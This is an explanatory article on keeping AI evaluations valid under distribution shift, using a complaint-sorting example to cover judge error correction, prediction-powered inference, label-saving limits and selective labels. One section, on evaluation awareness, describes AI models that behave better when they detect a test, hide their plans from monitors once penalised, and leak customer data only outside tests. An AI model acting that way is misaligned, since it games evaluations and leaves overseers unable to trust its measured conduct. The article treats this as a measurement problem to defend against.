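A label that passed every check last year can become misleading when the cases change, even if the labeling method stays the same. Suppose a company uses an AI to sort customer complaints by department. Staff can't check every answer, so a second language model, the judge, reads each complaint and passes or fails the AI's choice. In January, staff compare several hundred of the judge's verdicts with their own and find them good enough. By June, the company sells different products and the developer has updated the sorting AI. How far the January check still applies depends on what has changed.

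### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the complaint and the AI's answer, which are all the judge can see in a case. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Truong and Koyejo distinguish three kinds of distribution shift according to which probabilities change.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X) |
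| Prior probability shift | P(Y), the share of correct outputs | P(X given Y) |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X), the chance that a case which looks a certain way is correct | Possibly P(X) |

The company would see covariate shift if it started selling furniture and received more complaints about damage in transit. The AI would still sort these complaints as well as before.

Prior probability shift would occur if the developer released a worse version of the AI that made more mistakes of the same kinds as before. Many writers call this "label shift", though the shift is in how often the outputs are actually wrong.

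An example of concept drift is a new rule in June that sends refund requests to a separate team instead of to billing. The answer "billing" is now wrong for the same complaint it was correct for in May. A judge that still follows the old rule will pass that answer, so the relation between the judge's label and the truth has changed. Updating the judge can also change this relation.

### A judge whose error changes sign

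Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 80% of the AI's answers are correct, the judge passes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76,

so it reports 76%, which is 4 points too low. If the AI gets worse and only 40% of its answers are correct, the judge passes

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48,

which is 8 points too high. The judge treats correct and wrong answers exactly as it did before. But there are now fewer correct answers for it to reject by mistake and more wrong ones for it to accept. The two kinds of mistake cancel when two thirds of the answers are correct. Above that level the judge understates the AI's accuracy, and below it the judge overstates it.

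The company would therefore see a fall of 28 points when the real fall was 40. It can undo this with a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (reported share − pass rate for wrong answers) / (pass rate for correct answers − pass rate for wrong answers).

In the example, the formula recovers both true figures, since (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7 = 80% and (0.48 − 0.2)/0.7 = 40%. Liu and Chen divide by the same quantity to correct scores for a noisy trial.

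Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula for language models that act as judges. They show that several other corrections fail when the share of correct answers changes. For instance, the company might find in January that the judge's figure is 4 points too low and add 4 points to every later figure. After the AI got worse, the company would report 52% correct when the true share was 40%. The basic form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many automatic ones, has the same weakness if the human labels come from an earlier period.

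Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the rates from people's votes. But the researchers drew the calibration and test cases at random from the same collection, so the two sets did not differ systematically. Their evidence about sets that do differ comes from algebra and a simulation, both of which hold the judge's error rates fixed.

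### When the judge's error rates move

Under concept drift, the judge's error rates change. For example, the new rule on refunds might lead the judge to pass 40% of wrong answers instead of 20%, while the company keeps using the old rates in the formula.

| Share of answers that are correct | Judge passes correct / wrong answers | Judge reports | Corrected with the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% / 20% | 76% | 80% |
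| 40% | 90% / 20% | 48% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% / 40% | 80% | 86% |
| 40% | 90% / 40% | 60% | 57% |

In the third row, the judge's own figure happens to be right, and the correction makes it wrong. In the last row, the correction removes only 3 of the 20 points of error. The company can't tell from the judge's reports which row matches its situation.

The judge's error rates can also change under covariate shift. Suppose the judge passes 10% of wrong answers to short complaints and 40% of wrong answers to long ones. If a third of the wrong answers concern long complaints, it passes 20% of wrong answers overall. If that share rises to two thirds, it passes 30%, even though its rate for each kind of complaint hasn't changed. The company could avoid the problem by measuring the rates for short and long complaints separately and correcting each group's figure.

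Whether the labeller stays reliable matters most for rare events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms cause most of the error when violations are rare, and warns that correcting for the labeller's errors gives wrong results if it makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen content. Suppose 1% of posts break a rule, and the labeller catches 90% of them. If its false alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%, a correction that uses the old rate gives an estimate of 2.1%, about twice the true figure.

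A judge can also miss a whole class of mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for AI agents that handle customer transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge catches a fifth of all defects and raises no false alarms, flags on 10% of conversations imply defects in 50%. But on one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, and the number of defects it missed can't be estimated from zero flags.

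Replacing one AI with another also shifts the cases a judge has to score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points. A second judge put Gemma 11.5 points behind before the correction and 21.8 points behind after it. The 95% intervals all excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident, wrongly, that Qwen was more accurate.

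The correction did this because it divides by the difference between the judge's two pass rates. A 1-point mistake becomes 1.4 points when that difference is 0.7 and 10 points when it is 0.1. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but with the first judge the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A refined version of prediction-powered inference, calibrated separately on each model, did pick the right winner in biology, although it estimated the lead at about 14 points.

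The same failure occurred in a milder form on Fiedler's mathematics questions. The models were almost equally accurate and the judges seemed to treat them alike, yet with both judges the shared correction wrongly showed one model as the clear winner. A company that swaps its complaint-sorting AI for a rival's should therefore have staff check some of the judge's verdicts on the new AI before comparing the two.

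### Levels can fall while the ranking holds

A change in the cases being scored may make a score a poor measure of accuracy but leave it good for choosing between systems. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs identify what a photograph shows. After researchers had tuned programs to it for almost a decade, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They used the same website and similar upload dates as the originals, and gave the people who labelled the images the same instructions.

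Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. But the order of the programs hardly changed, and a straight line predicted each program's new accuracy from its old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The expected score on the new photographs was 68.6% for a program that scored 80% on the old ones and 57.5% for one that scored 70%, so the better program's expected lead grew from 10 points to 11.

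Scores fell less on the new photographs for the most recent programs than for older ones. Overfitting to the old photographs would have had the opposite effect, since developers had had the longest to tune the most recent programs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the programs' scores almost exactly matched their old ones.

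The effect on the principal depends on its decision rule. A principal that picks the top-scoring system needs only a stable ranking. The program that led on the old photographs came third on the new ones with 72.2%, but the new leader also scored 72.2%, so choosing the old leader would have lost almost no accuracy.

A rule with a pass mark is reliable only if scores stay at about the same level on new cases. A principal who required 75% accuracy would have approved the old leader at 82.9% and then received 72.2% on new cases. The company runs the same risk if it lets the AI send complaints straight to departments whenever its accuracy is above some figure, or if it launches any product with a forecast above 0.6. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise argues that the ImageNet evidence supports claims about which model is better far more than claims about error rates.

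The company can sometimes replace a pass mark, such as 90% of complaints sorted correctly, with a test of whether the new AI does better than the present one on the same complaints. If harder complaints lower both scores equally, the comparison still gives the same result. This doesn't help if the company has no acceptable present system, because the best of several bad systems may still be too bad to use.

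### Whether rankings hold for language models and agents

Rankings held up well on ImageNet, but the evidence for language models is more mixed. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared 29 models on exams written in several languages and on translations of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test in English. For three of the native exams, the translated test ordered roughly 94% of model pairs the same way as the exam did, and the top five models were the same. For a test of facts about Sweden, the order matched for only about 75% of pairs.

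The close agreement on the three exams is weaker evidence than it seems. As *Gold vs. Translation* points out, strong models do well on most tests, so two tests can agree on the ranking even if they have little else in common. The company would learn more by comparing only the few systems it might buy, which are probably close in general ability.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports how well public rankings predicted rankings on hidden tasks in an industrial maintenance contest for AI agents. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. For planning tasks, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, and the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

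The planning result resembles ImageNet in that levels fell while much of the order survived, but the order was less stable. Part of the instability may come from the scoring, since the 20 teams had only eight different public scores between them. Patel and colleagues also cite an analysis of six quite different agent benchmarks, where the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. (They cite the ImageNet study as an example of rankings failing under a modest shift, which is the opposite of what Recht and colleagues found.)

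Rankings are least reliable when the test and the real task differ in kind. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how language models ranked on tests of common sense and on tasks people might use them for. Models typically moved six or seven places between the two rankings, and the top three models in each had little overlap. The paper tested mainly older, freely available models, such as Pythia from 2023 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024, so current systems might behave differently.

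Even without any shift, a benchmark may fail to rank the top systems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined published results on SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. The two leading agents each solved 396 of the 500 problems. The ten best agents all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish any of them. A statistical test could not separate any of the 29 pairs of adjacently ranked agents in the top thirty. It did separate 14 of 23 pairs on a larger set of 2,294 problems, where the agents differed far more in ability.

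"Take the best" is therefore a weak guide among the leaders, though if two agents are really almost equally good at the company's work, the company loses little by choosing the wrong one. The danger is that agents with equal scores could respond differently to a shift. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this when they compared harnesses. One harness did better than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o. Different teams submitted these results, so the teams' effort may explain part of the reversal. Still, a company that picks a harness with one model and later changes the model should test the choice again.

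### When the AI can tell a test from real work

Some shifts exist only because of evaluation awareness, meaning that the AI notices it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Researchers usually detect it by reading the model's written reasoning, so they may miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. If developers train on this rate, it could also fall because the model stops writing its awareness down, just as the model that Baker and colleagues penalised for revealing its plans learned to leave them out.

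Awareness does no harm to a score if the AI behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Let t be the share of test items that the AI takes for tests, f the share of real cases that it wrongly takes for tests, and d the improvement in its accuracy when it thinks someone is checking. Then

test score − accuracy in real work = (t − f) × d.

Suppose the company again mixes already-sorted complaints into live work, and the AI sorts 95% correctly when it thinks it is being tested and 80% otherwise, so d is 15 points. If it recognises 2% of the already-sorted complaints and never mistakes a live one for a test, its score is 0.3 points too high. The error grows to 3.1 points if it recognises 20.6% of them and to 15 points if it recognises them all. The score would be accurate if the AI suspected a test equally often in both kinds of complaint, however often that was.

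The consequences are worse when the company is looking for rare misconduct. Suppose an AI reveals private customer data in 1% of real cases, but never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises a fifth of the test items, the company measures a rate of 0.8%, which is close enough to the true rate to reveal the problem. If it recognises nearly all of them, the company finds nothing. The items designed to tempt the AI matter most, but they are often the most artificial and so may be the easiest to recognise.

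Known-answer items may also be recognizable because they mention discontinued products, contain fewer spelling mistakes or appear more than once. The company could train a simple program to distinguish them from real complaints. If the program succeeds, the AI probably could too, but if it fails, the AI might still detect a difference that the program missed.

A safer method is to choose the test items after the AI has done the work. Staff pick 100 of the day's complaints at random, sort them without seeing the AI's answers, and then compare the results. The AI may know that someone checks a share of its work, but it can't tell which complaints will be checked because nobody has chosen them yet. The known-answer items become random audits, which take the same staff time for every new batch.

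If the company must use prepared items, it can try to score only those that the AI doesn't seem to recognise as tests. This treats recognition as covariate shift, with too many test-like cases in the sample, and it works only if some prepared items look like real cases. If every test item carries a clue that real cases lack, the company can't learn from the test how the AI behaves without that clue.

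### When use changes the cases

People also adapt to what a system rewards. Suppose the AI handles a complaint faster if it contains the word "urgent". At first, 100 of every 1,000 complaints use the word, and 80 of those really are urgent. Customers learn of this, and soon another 300 with routine problems use the word too. Now only 80 of the 400 complaints that use it are urgent, so the share has dropped from 80% to 20%. This is concept drift, and the AI caused it by using the word to decide which complaints to handle faster.

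Truong and Koyejo describe a similar change in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose. Scores jumped after the first edition. Truong and Koyejo attribute the jump to companies learning which indicators the index measured and disclosing those, rather than becoming more open in general. They add that a developer whose funding or reputation depends on a benchmark has a reason to improve on that benchmark instead of on the wider skill.

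Software benchmarks show signs of becoming less reliable on new cases. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a continuously updated set of problems like those in SWE-bench. The best agent solved 23.0% of the problems from projects that SWE-bench also uses, but only 18.9% of those from other projects, even though the other projects generally had less code. One explanation is that developers had tuned their agents to the familiar projects. The agents also scored far lower on the new set than on SWE-bench, but some of that gap may reflect harder problems.

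Such adaptation isn't always harmful. A decade of tuning to ImageNet produced programs that also did better on new photographs, and Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in most Kaggle contests. Those competitors were adapting to large tests with fixed right answers, whereas customers who write "urgent" or fraudsters who learn what a filter looks for change the cases themselves.

### Which remedy suits which shift

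No single remedy deals with every kind of shift.

| Remedy | The mix of inputs changes | The share of correct outputs changes | The relation between label and truth changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting test items | Corrects it if the test includes every kind of case | Does not correct it | Does not correct it |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | Needs error rates for each kind of case | Corrects it | Fails |
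| Fresh test items with checked answers | Measures the new level | Measures the new level | Measures the new level until the next change |
| Monitoring inputs | Detects it | Sometimes detects it | Misses it if the inputs look the same |

Reweighting gives more weight to the kinds of case that are underrepresented in the test. Each item's weight is its kind's share of real work divided by that kind's share of the test. Truong and Koyejo's example is a mathematics benchmark with 60% algebra, 20% geometry and 20% combinatorics, for a use where the three are equally common. Algebra items get a weight of 5/9, and the others get 5/3. If a model solves 90% of the algebra, 60% of the geometry and 50% of the combinatorics, reweighting lowers its score from 76% to 67%.

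Reweighting loses some precision because a few items now count for a lot. Reweighting 100 items in this way leaves about as much information as 77 unweighted ones. If the real work includes a topic that the benchmark lacks, there are no items on that topic to weight. If the correct answers have changed, reweighting just gives a more representative average of outdated scores.

Principals can also choose weights to improve a ranking. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reweighted six benchmarks to make their rankings of models agree better with an outside ranking, such as one based on people's preferences. Weights fitted on small and medium-sized models also improved the rankings of much larger ones. This could help a company choose the best system, but the top-ranked system could still fall short of a pass mark.

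Fresh test items are the only remedy in the table that can measure all three kinds of shift, provided that people check the answers against current rules. If the items are dated, the company can also see when performance changed. But a lower score on new items may mean only that they are harder, as happened with ImageNet. To tell whether the items got harder or the AI got worse, the company can keep an old version of the AI and run it on each new set. If the old version scored 85% last year and scores 78% on this year's complaints, about 7 points of any fall in the current version's score are probably due to the complaints rather than the AI.

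### Watching for shift before the outcomes arrive

Sometimes nobody can check the answers yet. A bank may not learn for weeks or months whether a payment was fraudulent, because it has to wait for customers to report charges they didn't make. In the meantime, banks often watch whether the inputs have changed. A common measure is the population stability index. For each kind of case, it multiplies the change in that kind's share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and adds up the results. A change from the algebra-heavy mix above to equal thirds gives

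(0.33 − 0.6) × log(0.33/0.6) + 2 × (0.33 − 0.2) × log(0.33/0.2) ≈ 0.29.

By the usual rule of thumb, anything above 0.2 is a significant shift.

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested monitoring of this kind on about 590,000 payment transactions, introducing artificial shifts into the data and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators detected the shifts in every test where the inputs changed, including those where the link between inputs and fraud changed at the same time. The monitoring did not detect any of the shifts in which only that link changed.

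Better software can't remove this blind spot, because inputs that look exactly as before contain no sign that their meaning has changed. The company would miss the new refund rule in the same way, since customers would keep writing the same complaints. Real fraudsters may be harder to catch than Solozobov's artificial shifts suggest, because they have a reason to make their payments look normal.

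Input monitoring also raises false alarms. A surge in furniture complaints would push the index above 0.2 even if the AI and the judge handled them perfectly. Stopping work at every alarm wastes effort, and a principal who has seen many false alarms may ignore a real one.

Some methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases. One uses the AI's confidence, so if the AI is 90% sure on average, its estimated accuracy is 90%. This works while the confidence is well calibrated. After the refund rule changes, the AI will be just as confident in answers that are now wrong, and the estimate will stay at 90%. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) found that methods for predicting performance on new subjects were unreliable even for rankings, with results that varied by model and subject.

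A change in meaning therefore shows up only when someone compares the label with a current true answer. If staff check 50 refund requests in the week after the rule changes, they will probably see it at once, whereas the company may not find out for two months if it waits for customers to complain about misdirected refunds.

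## How much ground truth a stand-in still needs

Checking labels against true answers takes staff time, so the company wants to check as few as it safely can. A language model can judge 100,000 sorted complaints overnight, while an employee may need a week to check 200. A good judge can make those 200 checks seem almost unnecessary. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most systems that use such judges either treat the judges' verdicts as ground truth or adjust them by rules of thumb.

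In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can replace at most about half of the true labels.

### Correcting the judge with a random audit

The proof concerns methods that use a few true labels to correct many proxy labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these. The method averages the proxy label over all outputs, then adds the average of the true label minus the proxy label in a random audited sample.

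Suppose the judge passes 80% of a very large batch of sorted complaints. Staff check 200 of them at random and find that the judge wrongly passed 12% and wrongly failed 2%. The corrected share of complaints that the AI sorted correctly is

80% − 12% + 2% = 70%.

The margin of error depends on the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the truth. The difference is 1 for a wrong pass, −1 for a wrong fail and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.13/200), or about 5 points. Without the judge, the variance would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the margin about 6.4 points, and the company would need about 323 checks to reduce it to 5 points.

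The judge helps because it scores every complaint in the batch. If it marks 82% of the audited complaints as correctly sorted but only 80% of all complaints, the audited ones are probably a little easier than average. If staff find that the AI sorted 72% of the audited complaints correctly, the method lowers the estimate for the whole batch to 70%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on error rates measured earlier, but this method measures the judge's errors on the current batch. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor judge therefore makes the estimate less efficient but not invalid. In its original form, the method can give a wider margin than the true labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this with a weight that adjusts the estimate between the original method and the true labels alone. In our example, the best weight on the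 judge is 0.75, which reduces the margin to 4.8 points, the same margin that 350 checks would give without the judge, using only 200.

The audited sample must be random and must not have been used to tune the judge. In Wahi's test of code quality, for example, a language model supplied most of the reference scores. Its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, but this was measured only on the 15 code directories that the team had used to adjust it. Its average error on the other 39 may well be larger.

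A company with few true labels can use each one to tune the judge and to check it. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) train the model on part of the labelled data, measure its errors on the rest, and rotate the parts so that every label serves both purposes. They found that this consistently gave more precise results than setting aside one fixed part for training.

### Why the saving stops at about half

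Dorner and colleagues show that the share of true labels a judge can save is at most the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. The correlation in the complaints example is 0.65, so the judge can save at most 43% of the labels. Saving 90% would require a correlation of 0.95.

They then show that the squared correlation is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. Roughly, the judge then makes mistakes at least as often as the model, so measuring the judge's mistakes takes many checks.

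For example, suppose the AI sorts 90% of complaints correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge is most useful if its only mistakes are failing correct answers. It then passes 80% of answers and fails 20%, half of them wrongly. The squared correlation is 0.44, so the company saves at most 44% of its checks. If the AI and the judge are both right 99% of the time, it saves at most 49%.

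The proof assumes that the true labels and the proxy labels are both yes-or-no, that staff audit a random sample of outputs, and that the estimate is right on average whatever the judge's error rates are. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts.

A judge that often agrees with the truth doesn't necessarily reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of answers at random. Its verdicts will match the truth 82% of the time, and its pass rate will equal the AI's accuracy, but the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. A better measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on correct and on wrong answers. Here it is 50%, the same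 as for a coin flip. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it as the main measure for such judges.

Even when the correction saves little, skipping it can be worse. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two newer models get all of those right plus some others, for totals of 86% and 90%. If the company uses the judge's answers as the key, the 86% model scores 98% and the 90% model scores 94%. The better model ranks lower because the key marks it wrong on every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

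### What the tests found

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two models' replies. The largest possible reduction in ground truth labels was below half in almost every comparison, even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. When the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, the only exceptions were strong models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

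These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on their age. A new model that beats all earlier ones still has no better model to judge it.

A more recent test suggests that some judges save very few true labels. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) had a small language model, Zephyr 7B, rate database queries written by another model. Although the judge had a correct query for comparison, its ratings correlated only weakly (0.20 to 0.28) with whether the queries worked. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, that saves at most 8% of true labels. A current frontier model would probably do better.

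The strongest case for stand-in labels comes from tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) tests AI agents on 101 tasks that require several software tools. Its judge agreed with human experts on the results with a kappa above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement that close would let a company collect about 70% fewer true labels. But this judge mostly had to allow for differences in answer format, which takes much less skill than doing the tasks.

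Dorner and colleagues' limit allows for this. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises to 75%, and if it makes a tenth as many, the maximum is 95%. In our first example, the judge was wrong on 14% of complaints and the model on 30%, which allows a saving of up to 77%, but the actual saving was 43%.

### Choosing which outputs to check

The company might also need fewer checks if it chose more carefully which answers to check. In the example where both the AI and the judge are right 90% of the time, every answer the judge passes is correct. If the company knew that, it could check only the failed answers and would need a ninth as many checks as it would without a judge.

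This advantage shrinks if the judge passes even a small share of wrong answers. Suppose 2.5% of the answers the judge passes are wrong, while the AI is still right 90% of the time. The best plan is then to use 56% of the checks on passed answers, and the company needs more than half as many checks as it would without a judge. It can't know whether its judge passes this many wrong answers without checking some passed answers.

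*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead uses outside knowledge of how often the judge passes correct and wrong answers in the estimate. Suppose the company is sure that its judge passes between 95% and 99% of correct answers and between 35% and 45% of wrong ones. If the judge passes 80% of a large batch, the true share of correct answers must be between 65% and 75%. This is about as precise as the audit of 200 and requires no new checks, but it is valid only if those ranges still hold for the current AI and complaints.

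Removing a supposed bias without any true labels is risky. LLM judges often prefer long answers, so a company might correct for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on tasks where the judge picks the best few answers. The correction helped on a set where length was unrelated to quality. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human ratings, and the correction made the selection worse. On another set, the share of the two best answers that the method found fell from 58% to 52%. The company needs some true labels to learn whether length is a bias or a sign of quality.

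### The options that nobody tries

All these corrections assume that the principal can get a true label for any output it picks. This holds for complaints, because staff can check a failed answer as easily as a passed one. When the true label is a real outcome, a deterministic decision rule prevents the principal from getting labels for some outputs.

Suppose the company runs its quick check on 1,000 ideas for small products, and 400 pass. The company launches only those 400, and 300 succeed. It now knows that a pass is right 75% of the time, but not how many of the 600 rejected ideas would have succeeded. That number could be anywhere from zero to 600, so the check's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Launching more products under the same rule will never narrow that range.

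Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to return, so the known outcomes aren't a random sample of all cases.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the same problem while advising a small-loans company. He could look up whether the borrower repaid when an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but not when an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because no loan was made. Suppose the second kind of case makes up 10% of applications. These cases would raise the AI's error rate by 10 points relative to the officers' if all the applicants would have defaulted, and lower it by 10 points if all would have repaid.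 The comparison is therefore uncertain by 20 points, however many applications the company has on file.

Reweighting the known cases can't supply outcomes for a kind of case that never gets approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. The paper suggests filling in missing labels where experts consistently agree. For instance, if every buyer would reject a product, the company could count it as a failure. These labels are only as reliable as the buyers' judgment.

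Differences in leniency between decision-makers can also supply missing outcomes. If some bail judges release 90% of defendants and others 70%, and cases are assigned at random, the lenient judges' cases include outcomes for the kinds of defendants whom strict judges would detain. Researchers can start with the defendants whom the lenient judges released, remove those whom an algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate falls to 70%, and compare the results with the strict judges'. D'Amour describes a newer method that combines outcomes from strict and lenient decision-makers and gives tighter limits than the most lenient group alone. Neither method works for a company that applies one fixed rule to every case, because its decisions don't vary in leniency.

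### A few random exceptions

The company can estimate how many good ideas the quick check turns away by launching a random 30 of the 600 rejected ideas. If six succeed, it can estimate that about 120 of the 600 would have succeeded, so the quick check turned away about 29% of all the good ideas. With only 30 launches, the plausible range for that share is roughly 10% to 41%, but before the experiment it was 0% to 67%.

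A company that already launches some rejected ideas at random to keep its adviser honest also gets a label from each of those launches. Labels accumulate slowly if the chance of launch is small. At 1%, the company gets one label per 100 rejections on average.

The company can reduce the cost by trying only ideas that narrowly missed the cutoff. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) tested a similar approach on income and credit data. The approach corrected the biased estimates, but only after enough cases had accumulated. For one group with 1,080 cases, the estimate was still off when the data ran out. The company would also learn nothing about ideas far below the cutoff.

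Auditing some of the rejected ideas would cost much less than launching them, but would give the company only an opinion of each.

### How many cases to check

To know an error rate to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the company needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

random cases, where p is the error rate. Since it doesn't know p yet, it can plan for the worst case, which is one half. For a margin of 5 points that gives 385 cases.

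| Margin | Cases if the error rate is unknown | Cases if it is about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 139 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checked cases. The size of the whole batch hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so a company with a million complaints needs about as many checks as one with 20,000.

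These numbers apply to each error rate separately. If the judge passes 80% of complaints, a random sample of 385 will include only about 77 that it failed, so the error rate among failed complaints will have a margin of error of 11 points. To get 385 failed complaints, the company would have to check about 1,925 random complaints, or sample the passed and failed ones separately.

The margin of error the company needs depends on the decision. If it only wants to know whether more than half of the rejected ideas are good, and the true share is 20%, a few dozen trials will usually be enough.

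### How long a check lasts

A check covers only the model, judge and cases the company had at the time. A judge's errors can differ from one model to the next, as they did in Fiedler's comparison, so each new model needs its own audit. A company that audits 200 outputs for each of six new models in a year needs 1,200 true labels, even if the judge never changes.

Repeating the check may be impossible when the labels come from scarce experts. *EuroExec* (2026) uses human evaluators to test language models on decisions that European executives face. It warns that adding newer models becomes less feasible over time because the organisers lose access to the original experts. A new panel would also give somewhat different scores, so the organisers would have to compare the panels statistically or repeat the whole study.

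When outcomes arrive late, a company has to choose between a large sample and a recent one. If outcomes take 180 days to arrive and the company tries ten rejected ideas a week, it needs about nine months to start 385 trials and another six to get the last results. By then the oldest trial is fifteen months old. If the market is changing, a smaller sample would be less precise but more relevant. Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly evaluate fraud models over 120 days or more.

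When staff can label outputs immediately, a small continuous audit is better than an annual one. Suppose staff check 20 random complaints a week, and a new refund rule raises the judge's error rate from 14% to 34%. The expected number of errors in the weekly sample rises from about three to seven, so the company will probably notice within a few weeks.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the company tests each week's sample for a change at the usual 95% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Solozobov points to confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at them. They are wider than ordinary intervals for the same number of cases, so the company would take longer to detect a real change.

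### Checking a judge without any answers

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a way to test a judge with no true labels at all. He intends it for fields where labels hardly exist, and applies it to West Frisian, a language with few speakers. His "No-Data Algorithm" adapts a method from cryptography in which someone proves that they know a secret by answering random challenges.

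It requires a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a rule that turns the answers into a label. For example, the rubric for complaints might ask whether the customer mentions a payment and whether they want money back, and the rule might send a complaint to the refunds team if both answers are yes. For each complaint, the test runs in rounds:

1. The judge labels the complaint and produces a similar one that should get the same label for the same reasons.
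2. A verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One tests whether parts of the new complaint meet the same criteria as parts of the old one. The other tests whether the complete list of answers is the same for both.
3. If the judge fails, the test ends. Otherwise another round begins.

A bluffing judge can prepare for only one of the two challenges. De Wynter puts its chance of passing a round at 1 in 4, so its chance of passing three is 1 in 64. The algorithm reverses some of the labels on which the judge failed. The share of complaints on which the judge succeeded measures how far to trust it.

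The guarantee holds only if the rubric and the rule fully determine the correct label. If the company doesn't know the real rubric and rule, it can write its own, but the test then shows only that the judge follows the company's version. For example, a judge that still applied last year's refund rule would pass every round if the rubric also contained that rule.

De Wynter's accuracy result also assumes that the judge bluffs on exactly the items it labels wrongly. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of items, and the algorithm reverses 40% of the labels that fail. If the assumption holds, three rounds can raise accuracy to about 88%. If the judge also fails the challenges on half of the items it labels correctly, because it is bad at producing similar examples, accuracy falls to about 72%. A judge also seems able to pass on items it labels wrongly, because both challenges compare the two complaints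 and neither checks the label. For example, it could write good matching complaints but always choose the wrong team.

The company could use the algorithm as a cheap first test to reject judges unable to apply a written rubric. The algorithm can't replace the random audit, because only a comparison with true answers can show that the rubric itself is wrong.
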